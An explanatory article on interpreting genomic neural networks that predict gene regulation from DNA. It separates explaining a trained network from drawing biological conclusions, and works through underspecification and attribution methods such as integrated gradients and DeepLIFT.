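# Explaining a genomic neural network versus using it to discover biology

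## How neural networks predict gene regulation from DNA

A sequence-to-function model is a neural network that takes a DNA sequence and predicts what a laboratory experiment would measure there, such as how much of a certain protein is bound to the DNA or how much RNA a gene produces. Geneticists use these models to guess which mutations matter for disease, and bioengineers use them to design new sequences. Researchers also interpret them, which means probing a trained network or examining its components to find out what it has learned from the data. Some do this to explain the network itself, while others use the network as a tool to learn how the genome works. Both groups use similar methods and publish similar figures, so telling their aims apart takes some knowledge of the biology, the experiments and the networks.

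### Genes and how cells control them

DNA is a long chain built from four chemical bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion bases. Genes are the stretches of DNA that cells copy into RNA, and many of those RNAs serve as templates for proteins. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same DNA, but a liver cell differs from a neuron because different genes are active in it. Gene regulation is the process that controls which genes are active in each cell.

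Much of gene regulation depends on transcription factors, proteins that bind DNA and help turn genes up or down. Each tends to bind a short DNA pattern called a motif, typically 6 to 20 bases long. The GATA family, which blood cells need to develop, favours sequences such as AGATAA. In random DNA with equal amounts of each base, a given six-base sequence would appear by chance about once every 4,096 positions, or some 700,000 times along one strand of a genome the size of ours. But GATA proteins occupy only a small share of their possible sites in any one cell type. Which sites they occupy depends partly on neighbouring motifs and the other proteins in the cell.

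Motifs cluster in regulatory regions such as promoters and enhancers. A promoter lies at the start of a gene, where copying into RNA begins. An enhancer raises a gene's activity from further away, sometimes from hundreds of thousands of bases. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* that 465 of 471 experimentally validated enhancer–gene pairs fell within a million bases.

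Gene regulation also depends on how DNA is packaged. Cells wrap their DNA around proteins called histones to form chromatin, which can be tightly or loosely packed. Transcription factors have trouble reaching tightly packed DNA, while active promoters and enhancers usually lie open. Biologists call this openness chromatin accessibility. Some transcription factors bind only where the DNA is already open, and others help to open it.

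Avsec and colleagues note that more than 98% of the genetic variation observed in humans lies outside the protein-coding parts of genes. The main reason for training a network on regulatory DNA is that it has no equivalent of the simple lookup table that translates the letters of protein-coding DNA into amino acids.

### What the experiments measure

ChIP-seq locates one chosen protein along the genome. Researchers chemically fix proteins to the DNA they touch, break the DNA into fragments, and use an antibody to pull out the fragments that carry the chosen protein. They then sequence short pieces of these fragments, known as reads, and match each read to its place in a reference genome. Reads pile up where the protein was bound. Koo and Ploenzke (2020), in *Deep learning for inferring transcription factor binding sites*, describe the usual next step, in which software marks the pile-ups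 that stand out statistically from the background as "peaks", and warn that this step is noisy.

ATAC-seq measures chromatin accessibility. An enzyme cuts the DNA it can reach and attaches sequencing tags, so reads accumulate in open chromatin. The enzyme also cuts some sequences more readily than others, which biases the data. DNase-seq, an older method, measures accessibility with a different enzyme, while RNA-seq counts RNA.

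A reporter assay tests short pieces of DNA individually rather than surveying the genome as it is. Researchers put a piece next to a gene whose output is easy to measure and see how strongly the piece drives that gene. Massively parallel reporter assays test many thousands of pieces at once.

All of these assays measure the cell indirectly. A ChIP-seq peak can arise because the protein was bound to a second protein that was bound to the DNA. An ATAC-seq peak marks open DNA, but it doesn't identify what opened it, and the region may not regulate anything. Standard versions of both assays pool large numbers of cells, so a moderate ChIP-seq signal, for example, may mean weak binding in all of them or strong binding in a few.

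Reporter assays can test cause and effect because the experimenter chooses the sequence. But they test it outside its native chromatin, as Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues point out in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The results also depend on the host cell. In *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe*, Klie, Laub and colleagues (2023) reanalysed an experiment on 79,838 plant promoters, each 170 bases long, which an earlier team had tested in tobacco leaves and maize cells. Networks trained on one system predicted its activity scores well, but performance dropped markedly when Klie and colleagues combined the scores from the two, because the same promoters behaved differently in each plant.

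The "function" in "sequence-to-function" means only molecular activity as these assays record it. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes from the term what happens at the level of the cell or the organism.

### From 1,000 letters to a predicted signal

Suppose a neural network receives 1,000 bases of human DNA, with the sequence AGATAA starting at position 480, and predicts the ATAC-seq signal in a type of blood cell. The numbers below are invented and much simpler than those in a real network, but the operations are typical.

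The first step turns letters into numbers. One-hot encoding gives every base four slots, one per letter, and puts a 1 in the matching slot and 0 in the others. The six letters of interest become:

| | A | G | A | T | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **G** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **T** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The input is a 1,000 by 4 grid that contains only the DNA sequence. It does not include gene names, a list of known motifs, or information about which proteins the cell contains.

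Next comes a convolution layer. It consists of filters, small grids of weights that slide along the sequence and produce a score at every position. For a filter six bases wide, the score at position *i* is

*z*(*i*) = *W*₁(*s*ᵢ) + *W*₂(*s*ᵢ₊₁) + … + *W*₆(*s*ᵢ₊₅)

where *s*ᵢ is the base at position *i* and *W*ₖ(*s*) is the filter's weight for base *s* in its *k*-th column. Take a filter with a weight of +1 for each letter of AGATAA and −1 for every other letter. A perfect match scores 6, a single mismatch brings the score down to 4, and random DNA averages −3. The layer then subtracts a threshold, here 4, and replaces negative results with zero. Position 480 keeps a value of 2, while a site with one wrong letter gets nothing.

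A six-base filter fits in 995 places on a 1,000-base input, so 300 filters produce a grid of 995 by 300. Pooling then shrinks the grid, for example by keeping only each filter's highest value in each run of five positions, which leaves 199 blocks. The GATA match now appears as a value of 2 in block 96.

A second convolution layer slides over these blocks. If its filters are seven blocks wide, each one covers 40 original bases, enough to respond to a GATA motif with a second motif nearby. Filters in deeper layers cover more bases. Some networks use dilated convolutions, which skip positions at regular intervals so their reach grows faster. Real filters are less tidy than the one above. Koo and Ploenzke explain that an ordinary network often spreads a motif over several filters and layers, so a first-layer filter may not correspond to a single protein.

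Many current models add self-attention layers to connect distant parts of the sequence. For every pair of positions, the layer computes a weight from the contents of both, then updates each position with a weighted sum over all positions. With 199 blocks, there are 39,601 pairs. The amount of computation grows with the square of the length, so long-input models compress the sequence first. *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model* (Linder, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) introduced Borzoi, which reduces 524,288 bases to 4,096 positions before applying attention. Each attention map still has almost 17 million pairs.

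The last step is an output head, often little more than a weighted sum of the features at each position. The ATAC-seq head might turn the 199 blocks into the predicted track, a curve of expected read counts with around 3 per block at the edges and 40 near block 96. A second head, for the same assay in liver cells, can use the same features but give GATA a weight near zero. The calculation does not include the blood cell's GATA proteins. Their effect, if the network has captured it, is contained in the weights of the blood head. Nagai and colleagues describe this as an assumption of fixed cellular context, in which the cell's proteins are an unobserved confounder.

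A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about a motif in one place applies everywhere else in the sequence. When Klie and colleagues instead connected every input base directly to every unit, and trained the network on ChIP-seq data for JunD, another transcription factor, it overfitted after a single pass through the data and could not usefully predict binding. Beyond the use of convolutions, architecture seems to matter less than one might expect. Nagai and colleagues find few architectures that clearly outperform the others, and in some comparisons well-tuned convolutional networks do as well as models with attention.

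### Training on one genome

The network's weights start out random. Developers cut the reference genome into windows, run each one through the network, and compare the prediction with the assay's measurement for that window. A loss function expresses the difference as a single number, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce it. Early models learned yes-or-no labels (peak or no peak). Most newer ones predict read counts, which substantially improves their predictions about single-letter mutations, according to Nagai and colleagues.

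To check that the network has not just memorised its training sequences, developers keep part of the genome out of training. This is often a whole chromosome, such as chromosome 3, which Klie and colleagues held out for JunD. Linder and colleagues instead held out randomly chosen sequences, on which Borzoi's predictions of RNA-seq coverage had an average correlation of 0.75 with the measurements. Across whole genes, the correlation was 0.87, but it fell to 0.58 after the team subtracted each gene's average to leave only the differences between samples. Much of Borzoi's accuracy therefore comes from predicting which genes are generally more active, and differences between tissues are harder to predict.

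Held-out chromosomes are also a weaker test than they look, because evolution has scattered related sequences across the genome. Nagai and colleagues warn that a near-copy of a test sequence may well be on a training chromosome. More fundamentally, the reference genome has just one version of each region. In *AlphaGenome*, a conference talk about a model trained on human and mouse DNA, Kosiorek describes the training data as "just two i.i.d. examples", meaning two independent samples. Such data include some regions with a GATA motif and others without one, but never the same region with and without the motif, which is the comparison that would isolate the motif's effect.

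To build AlphaGenome, the Google DeepMind model that Kosiorek was describing, Avsec and colleagues first trained networks on three quarters of the genome and tested them on the remaining quarter. They then trained a second set on the whole genome and used these as "teachers" for one final "student" network. The student learned to reproduce its teachers' predictions, including on randomly mutated sequences that no laboratory had measured. Without the random mutations, the student was worse at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression. The student is the network used to score mutations, but the held-out accuracy figures come from the first set of networks.

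### Genomic language models

A genomic language model is trained on DNA sequence alone, without assay data, to fill in missing bases or predict the next one. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues presented Evo 2, which predicts the next base, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. To score a mutation, researchers compare the probability that the model assigns to the sequence with and without the change. A large drop suggests that evolution rarely tolerates the mutation. The method works well for protein-coding DNA. Although Evo 2 was trained without annotations, its probabilities fell sharply for mutations in the start signals of genes and followed the three-letter pattern of the genetic code. Regulatory DNA is harder because many different sequences can do the same job and evolution conserves the individual bases only weakly. Nagai and colleagues report that language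 models trained on whole genomes often learn less informative representations of human regulatory regions than sequence-to-function models do.

### The models in use in late 2026

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Borzoi | 524,288 bases | 7,611 human tracks, in bins of 32 bases |
| AlphaGenome | 1 million bases | 5,930 human or 1,128 mouse tracks, down to single bases |
| AlphaGenome 2 | 1 million bases plus a tissue, cell type or cell state | regulatory activity and variant effects for that condition |
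| Evo 2 | up to 1 million bases | probability of the next base |

Borzoi is the oldest of these and still a common starting point. *Integrative Single-Cell Epigenomic Atlas Annotates the Regulatory Genome*, a mouse-brain study from February 2026, trained Borzoi further on about 1,400 tracks from its own maps of the mouse brain and from other related data. AlphaGenome predicts more kinds of measurement at finer resolution, and Avsec and colleagues report that it beat the best competing model on 22 of 24 track-prediction tests. They also list what remains difficult, including enhancers more than 100,000 bases from their gene and differences between tissues. AlphaGenome's weights are available for non-commercial use through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

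The newest model is AlphaGenome 2, which Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues announced on 11 November 2026 in *AlphaGenome 2*. Unlike the models described above, it takes a cell type or state as input along with the DNA sequence. It can also infer the cell type or state from a gene-expression measurement. Users can therefore vary part of the cellular context that earlier models held fixed. Access is more restricted than before. According to the *AlphaGenome 2* entry in Toolome's directory of biology software, DeepMind offers the model only through an online interface and has not released the weights, so outsiders can submit sequences and collect predictions but cannot examine the model's internal workings.

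Evo 2 is the most open of the four, because its team has published the weights, the code and the training data of 9 trillion base pairs. The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026.

A paper that interprets a sequence-to-function model might report that "the GATA motif drives accessibility here". This could mean that the network's predicted ATAC-seq signal depends on the motif, or that a GATA protein binds the motif in the cell and opens the chromatin.

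## Two questions: what the network computes and how the genome works

The statement "the GATA motif drives accessibility here" is a model explanation when it describes what one particular trained network computes. Anyone with access to the network can test it by scrambling AGATAA in the input and running the network again. If the predicted peak was 40 reads and stays at 40, the claim is wrong, or at least needs a qualification about some other motif that makes up for the loss. Measurements from real cells can't confirm or refute the claim, so a paper can correctly report that a network relies on a pattern that no protein binds.

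As a statement about blood cells, the same sentence is a biological inference, meaning a claim about the genome or the cell based on analysing a trained network. To test it, a researcher would have to edit the motif out of the cells' DNA, or remove the GATA protein, and then measure accessibility again. Rerunning the network cannot refute the claim. If the chromatin stays just as open after the experiment, that is evidence against the inference, however strongly the network depends on the motif.

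The two goals have different standards of success. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network does, and biologically valid if it matches what happens in the cell. Only evidence from outside the network can establish biological validity. An explanation is plausible if it looks sensible to an expert, but plausibility by itself is not evidence of faithfulness or validity. For example, a heat map that highlights GATA motifs in a blood-cell network looks sensible because biologists already know that GATA proteins matter in blood. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, warn that an explanation can match known biology by coincidence without reflecting what the model learned, and that people are more likely to notice and report matches than misses.

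Researchers in other fields make similar distinctions. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) separates a model's scientific content from how easily someone can compute or approximate it. Newton's law of gravitation would be just as easy to compute if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in the same units, but it would describe a different universe. For attribution scores, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) frame the choice as being "true to the model" or "true to the data".

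### Auditing a network and learning from it

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that interpretability research often mixes up what they call model audit and scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against answers she already knows to be right, or against a legal or ethical standard, whereas a scientist drawing inferences trusts the model because she hopes to learn something new from it.

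A genomics team may use the same heat map for both auditing and inference. Checking that a blood-cell network depends on GATA motifs is an audit, because the team knows in advance what it should find. If the network also depends on a motif that matches no known protein, proposing that an undiscovered regulator binds there is inference. Freiesleben and colleagues call auditing indispensable and advise scientists to rely on a model only after several rounds of it. But a successful audit supports a later inference more strongly when the two cases are alike. If a network had thousands of GATA sites to learn from, its success with them is weak evidence about a motif that occurs fifty times.

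Auditors may also study properties that have no counterpart outside the model, such as the behaviour of a single unit. For inference, the property has to correspond to something in the world. In a traditional scientific model, the individual parts do. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts students' mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese:

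predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

The 10.46 is the predicted grade for a student with an average Portuguese grade, and the 0.77 measures how strongly the two grades go together. The researcher then switches to a three-layer neural network that uses all the available information about each student. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but no weight in the network has this kind of meaning.

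Individual weights are hard to interpret. For example, suppose a convolution filter detects AGATAA with a threshold of 4. If we double its weights and threshold, and halve the weights that the next layer applies to its output, every prediction stays the same. The size of a weight therefore cannot by itself measure anything about GATA proteins. Single units are also hard to interpret. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a unit in an image-recognition network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. They conclude that analysing single elements is hopeless, but most of the research they draw on concerns images, and patterns spread over many units might still correspond to something in the world.

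In their account, the model represents the phenomenon only as a whole, through how it maps inputs to outputs. The change to the AGATAA filter described above doesn't affect that mapping, so the altered network represents the genome just as well as the original.

### What the whole function can represent

Training moves this function towards a target that depends on the loss. Let *X* be the DNA sequence of a window and *Y* the measured signal. The optimal predictor *m* is the function with the lowest expected error over the distribution that the data come from. If the loss is squared error, the optimal predictor is

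*m*(*x*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

which is the average signal for windows with sequence *x*. The Poisson loss common in models of read counts has the same optimum. With absolute error, the optimum is the median instead.

A trained network only approximates *m*. Freiesleben and colleagues reason that if even *m* could not answer a question, the trained network cannot answer it either. They call a question identifiable if someone could compute the answer from *m*, together with some knowledge of how the data are distributed. One identifiable question is how much ATAC-seq signal windows containing AGATAA have on average:

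E[*Y* | AGATAA present] = E[*m*(*X*) | AGATAA present]

We can compute the right-hand side by running *m* on the windows that contain the motif and averaging the outputs. But we cannot tell from *m* alone, even if it were trained on more data of the same kind, whether the protein at those sites is GATA1 or GATA2. The two proteins tend to bind similar motifs, and average accessibility does not distinguish them.

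Even for an identifiable question, the answer from a real network contains two kinds of error. Suppose the correct average, from *m*, is 20 reads. The trained network's average over every window with the motif is 17, so the model error is 3 reads. Its average over a sample of 500 of those windows is 17.6, so the estimation error is 0.6 reads. A larger sample reduces only the estimation error. In the student example, most of the uncertainty came from model error, and it was greatest for Portuguese grades below 8 and above 17.

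Researchers can measure part of the model error by retraining the network repeatedly and recording how much the answer varies. Retraining does not reveal a bias that all the networks share. Freiesleben and colleagues assume no such bias when they construct confidence intervals for the combined error, and they acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

### From association to cause

The optimal predictor describes which signals go with which sequences. Freiesleben and colleagues place this knowledge on the lowest rung of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The middle rung is for interventions, such as whether the chromatin would close if someone deleted a particular motif. The top rung is for counterfactuals, such as whether a patient's gene would have worked normally without the mutation. A network trained only on observations generally cannot answer either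 kind of question.

DNA sequence affects accessibility, and a change in accessibility does not rewrite the sequence, so the direction of causation is clear. It is harder to identify which part of the sequence is responsible. Evolution copies long stretches of DNA and keeps useful combinations of motifs together, so a motif with no effect can reliably indicate that a functional one is nearby. *Hold out the genome* (de Boer and Taipale, 2023) gives the example of LINE elements, sequences of 6,000 to 8,000 bases that have copied themselves until they occupy about 21% of the human genome. A network could associate the activity of these elements with whichever part of them has changed least over time, even if a different part is responsible. It would still predict their activity correctly on held-out chromosomes, because those contain LINE elements too.

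Freiesleben and colleagues list situations in which associations do reveal causes. In one, the inputs are causally independent of each other and the outcome depends on them, which poorly describes motifs in a natural genome. In another, the training data include interventions and the training method uses them.

A causal claim about a motif therefore depends on three inferences: from the explanation to the network, from the network to the data, and from the data to the cause. Any one of them can be wrong even if the other two are right.

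| Step | What has to be true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation to network | This network's prediction depends on the motif | Changing the motif in the input leaves the prediction the same |
| Network to data | The network's predictions match how the signal varies with sequence in the genome | Measurements of unseen windows differ from the predictions |
| Data to cause | The motif itself raises the signal | Editing the motif in cells leaves the signal the same |

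A model explanation depends only on the step from explanation to network, but a causal inference about the cell also depends on every step from the network to the cell. If any of these steps fails, the claim about the cell may still be true, but the network is no longer evidence for it.

Even then, the motif raises only an ATAC-seq signal, which is subject to the assay's enzyme bias and other limits. Zeitlinger, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* that an open but inactive enhancer may even act as a silencer, lowering a gene's activity, when repressive transcription factors bind it.

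### Two motifs that always occur together

The last step of the chain can fail even when every earlier step holds, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two motifs, A and B, always occur together in the genome. Let *a* be 1 if a sequence contains A and 0 otherwise, and define *b* the same way for B. The cell responds only to A, so the true signal is *y* = 2*a*. Three trained networks compute 2*a*, 2*b* and *a* + *b*, respectively.

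| Sequence | Network computing 2*a* | Network computing 2*b* | Network computing *a* + *b* | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither motif | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B only | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The genome contains only the kinds of sequence in the top two rows, which every network fits perfectly. Holding out a chromosome does not distinguish the networks, because A and B also occur together on that chromosome. Besides these three formulas, any function of the form 2*a* + *c*(*b* − *a*) fits perfectly, whatever the value of *c*, and so does the product 2*ab*, which gives a signal only when both motifs are present.

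A faithful explanation of the 2*a* network attributes the whole signal to A, one of the 2*b* network attributes it all to B, and one of the *a* + *b* network attributes half to each motif. All three explanations are true of their own networks, but only the first is also true of the cell, and nothing in the genomic data identifies it as the right one.

Training may even favour a wrong network. A linear model with inputs *a* and *b* that starts with both weights at zero and trains by ordinary gradient descent will end at *a* + *b*. This procedure finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

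Changing the motifs in a network's input shows which function the network computes, but not which one the cell follows. Testing the cell requires making DNA with only motif A and DNA with only motif B, then measuring the signal from each. Results of 2 and 0, respectively, would show that the cell responds only to A. If both were 1, the cell would be adding the two effects, and if both were 0, it would need the motifs together. A reporter assay could test this quickly, while editing the native site would keep the surrounding chromatin.

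Genomics has an advantage over many sciences here because experiments can answer questions that the training data cannot. Freiesleben and colleagues define the effect of one input, with the others held fixed, only for combinations that have a non-zero probability of occurring, and they warn against learning about the world from a model's behaviour on unrealistic data. In this example, sequences with A alone have a probability of zero. But researchers can order such a sequence and measure its effect in the laboratory. De Boer and Taipale put the price of a designed 300-base sequence at about 16 cents in 2023.

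De Boer and Taipale propose to solve the problem more generally by training networks on random DNA, in which A and B occur together only by chance. In yeast, de Boer's group measured the activity of more than 30 million random 80-base sequences, as much DNA as 184 yeast genomes. How well this will work in human cells is less clear. Taipale's group found promoter and enhancer activity in random DNA in human cells, but Nagai and colleagues describe random sequences as largely inactive in mammalian cells, which would leave few active examples to learn from.

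Near-duplicate features cause the same trouble as perfect duplicates, which are rare in real data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with polygenic scores, which add up the effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so it is hard to tell which one in a cluster matters, and developers usually keep one representative of each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, choosing different representatives each time. The scores were about equally accurate for held-out people from the mostly British population used to build them. Accuracy varied far more for people from other backgrounds, and it was only weakly correlated with accuracy in the British group (rank correlation 0.135).

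They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Motifs A and B are an example, because the right model and the wrong ones fit the data equally well. In the more familiar case, a misleading feature improves accuracy, so training favors the wrong model, as when a skin-cancer classifier relies on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions.

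### Where the network and the genome can differ

Since a statement can be true or false of the network, and independently true or false of the genome, there are four combinations.

| | True of the genome | False of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the network** | The CTCF motif raises CTCF binding | A variant raises a gene's expression, when in people it lowers it |
| **False of the network** | An enhancer raises the activity of a gene more than a million bases away | A base matters because it has a high score, when the score is an artefact of the method |

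CTCF, a protein that helps fold chromosomes, binds a long, distinctive motif. Zhou and colleagues tested five attribution methods on a model that predicts CTCF binding. With every method, the highest-scoring stretch of DNA covered more than half of the known binding site in most sequences. Removing the highest-scoring bases also lowered the predicted probability of binding. The drop was steepest for bases chosen by in silico mutagenesis, which changes the input one base at a time.

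A statement that a variant raises or lowers a gene's expression often describes the network's prediction correctly but not the variant's actual effect. *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang et al., 2023) compared the predictions of four leading models with gene expression in 421 people. The models' predictions reflected genetic differences for only a limited set of genes, and often had the direction wrong for those genes. *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression* (Sasse et al., 2023) found the same problem in data from 839 people and traced it to the models' poor representation of how motifs combine.

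Distant enhancers are the simplest example of a difference between what the network computes and how the genome works. Zeitlinger and colleagues report that enhancers can act over more than a million bases. Basenji2, a predecessor of Borzoi, takes 131,072 bases as input, so its predictions cannot depend on an enhancer that far away. The predictions may still be accurate. De Boer and Taipale point out that enhancers in a cluster often have similar activities. When they do, a network can use only one of them and still predict the gene's expression correctly.

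Finally, an explanation may be wrong about both the network and the genome. Some attribution methods calculate how the prediction would change with a slight shift from one letter towards another, although no DNA molecule has a base that is 99% A and 1% G. Nagai and colleagues explain that this introduces spurious components, which look like noise in the heat map. A base may therefore have a high score even though replacing it would change neither the prediction nor the cell.

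### The objection that accuracy is enough

One might reply that the distinction matters only for poor models. On this view, a network that accurately predicts laboratory measurements for DNA outside its training data must have learned the real mechanism, so explaining the network also explains the genome.

This is partly right. A network that predicted correctly for every possible sequence, including edited ones, would have to match the cell's response to DNA that contains A but not B. The 2*b* network would get that DNA wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues also stress that conclusions from a poorly fitting model are unreliable, so accuracy is necessary. But accuracy is usually measured on natural DNA, and Zhou and colleagues note that simple properties such as the share of G and C bases can predict some regulatory measurements without causing them.

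Accuracy also depends on whether a model is tested across genes or across people. *Personalized gene expression prediction in the era of deep learning* (2026), a review, describes relatively high correlations when models predict the expression of different genes in one person. Correlations are far lower for the same gene in different people, where models have to predict from the effects of individual variants.

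The most direct reply is that equally accurate networks can still differ. In *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) trained Basenji2 five times on the same human data with the same settings. Only the random elements of training varied, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. All five networks had similar accuracy on the test data. When the team compared two of them on held-out sequences, the median correlation between their predictions was above 0.9 for every type of assay.

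The team then ran the networks on expression quantitative trait loci (eQTLs), genetic variants associated with differences in a gene's expression across people. They used variants that statistical analysis had identified as likely causes, and recorded whether each network predicted higher or lower expression.

| Predictions of the five networks | Share of eQTLs |
|---|---|
| All correct | 29% |
| All wrong | 16% |
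| Some predicted a rise and others a fall | 55% |

The five networks made conflicting predictions for 71% of the variants, so at least one network was wrong about each of those variants. Yet "this network predicts higher expression with the variant" correctly explains the model whenever that network's output goes up. The networks had learned something about direction, since five random guesses would conflict about 94% of the time. But a researcher who had trained only one network would have had no warning that its prediction depended on the random seed.

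The networks also differed in which variants they relied on. Bajwa and colleagues used the networks to predict the expression of 3,259 genes from individual people's genomes, then correlated the predictions with the measurements. For 67% of the genes, the correlation was positive for some networks and negative for others. They then looked for the few variants that accounted for most of the variation in each network's predictions. For the genes with the most conflicting results, these variants tended to be unique to one network. Faithful explanations of two networks could therefore include different variants for the same gene.

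The five networks' results were more alike on coarser questions. Heat maps of their gene-activity predictions tended to highlight the same regulatory regions. The predicted direction of an effect was also usually more consistent when the team inserted a whole motif than when they mutated one of its bases. Karollus and colleagues (2023), in *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, likewise consider models such as Enformer, a later relative of Basenji2, useful for studying mutations in promoters. An accurate model is therefore better evidence that a promoter motif matters than that a particular variant raises expression.

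Retrained networks can agree and still be wrong. When all five Basenji2 networks predicted the same direction of effect for an eQTL, they were right about 65% of the time. Comparing the networks cannot expose the remaining errors, because all five make them.

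## What an attribution score says about the network and about the data

An attribution method scores each input base by how much it contributed to one prediction. Papers often draw these scores as letters of different heights, so a motif that the network relies on should appear as a cluster of tall letters. But "contributed" can mean several things, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that none is free of assumptions. Most of them have to define what it means for a feature to be absent, which is awkward for DNA because every position in the molecule holds one of the four bases.

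The methods also require a single number to explain. A network that predicts a whole track has thousands of outputs, so the researcher first reduces them to one number, such as the total reads in a window. Nagai and colleagues warn that the choice of reduction can strongly affect the scores. Below, *f*(*x*) is the reduced output for a sequence *x*, and *x*(*i*,*s*) is the entry for base *s* at position *i* of the one-hot grid.

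### Four ways to score a base

In silico mutagenesis changes one base at a time and reruns the network. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2021), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, average over the three possible replacements:

score(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − ⅓ × [sum of *f* over the three sequences with a different base at *i*]

Suppose the network predicts 40 reads for a sequence containing AGATAA. Replacing the G with each of the other three bases, and keeping the rest of the sequence fixed, gives predictions of 31, 28 and 34. Their average is 31, so the G scores 40 − 31 = 9. All four predictions are for possible DNA sequences. The drawback is that scoring 1,000 bases takes 3,000 extra predictions.

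Gradient times input uses calculus instead. The gradient ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*,*s*) is the rate at which the prediction changes as one entry of the grid increases. Multiplying by the input leaves only the gradient for the base that is present:

score(*i*) = Σₛ *x*(*i*,*s*) × ∂*f*/∂*x*(*i*,*s*)

One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all positions. The other bases again stay fixed, but the change is infinitely small, so it does not turn one base into another.

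Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which compares the sequence with a reference input *x*′, also known as a baseline. It moves in a straight line from the reference to the sequence and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG(*i*,*s*) = (*x*(*i*,*s*) − *x*′(*i*,*s*)) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*(*i*,*s*) d*α*

A position's score is the sum of the scores for its four letters. The scores for all positions add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. All positions move together from reference to input, and in practice software approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line between them.

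DeepLIFT also uses a reference but needs no path. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both inputs and compare the activity of every unit. If a unit's input differs from its reference value by Δ*x* and its output by Δ*y*, the basic version of the method gives it the multiplier

*m* = Δ*y* / Δ*x*

For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. DeepLIFT combines the multipliers backwards through the layers, much as backpropagation combines gradients, then multiplies the result for each input by that input's difference from the reference. These scores also add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

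### Why correct scores can differ

Suppose a network's prediction depends on two motifs whose strengths, *p* and *q*, range from 0 to 1. The formula for the prediction might add their effects, (*p* + *q*)/2, require only one motif, 1 − max(0, 1 − *p* − *q*), or require both, max(0, *p* + *q* − 1). All three formulas give 0 with neither motif and 1 with both at full strength. The table shows each motif's attribution score when both are present, relative to a reference with neither.

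| What the network computes | Remove one motif at a time | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Either motif is enough | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both motifs are needed | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The middle row is the example, which Shrikumar and colleagues call saturation, that they use to criticise mutagenesis and gradients. Either motif is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing and both score zero, although removing both would make the prediction collapse. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients avoid the zeros, but they give the same scores in all three rows, so a reader can't tell from their maps whether the motifs add, substitute for each other or cooperate.

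All of these scores are valid, but they measure different things. Removing a motif measures what happens if that motif alone disappears, while a complete method divides up the total difference from the reference. Zhou and colleagues found that methods often disagree about the same prediction, and some of that disagreement may come from this difference in what they measure. Using both kinds of score would distinguish the three rows, whereas using only one can mislead.

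Two complete methods can divide the output differently among the inputs. For a network that computes min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a reference of zero and inputs *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to *x*₁, because only the smaller input limits the result. RevealCancel, a DeepLIFT variant that handles positive and negative contributions separately, assigns half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

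The choice affected the results of a simulation by Shrikumar and colleagues. They inserted motifs for the transcription factors GATA1 and TAL1 into random 200-base sequences and trained a network to detect when both were present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and basic DeepLIFT sometimes gave a strong TAL1 motif no positive score, although the label depended on it. Using RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer fixed this.

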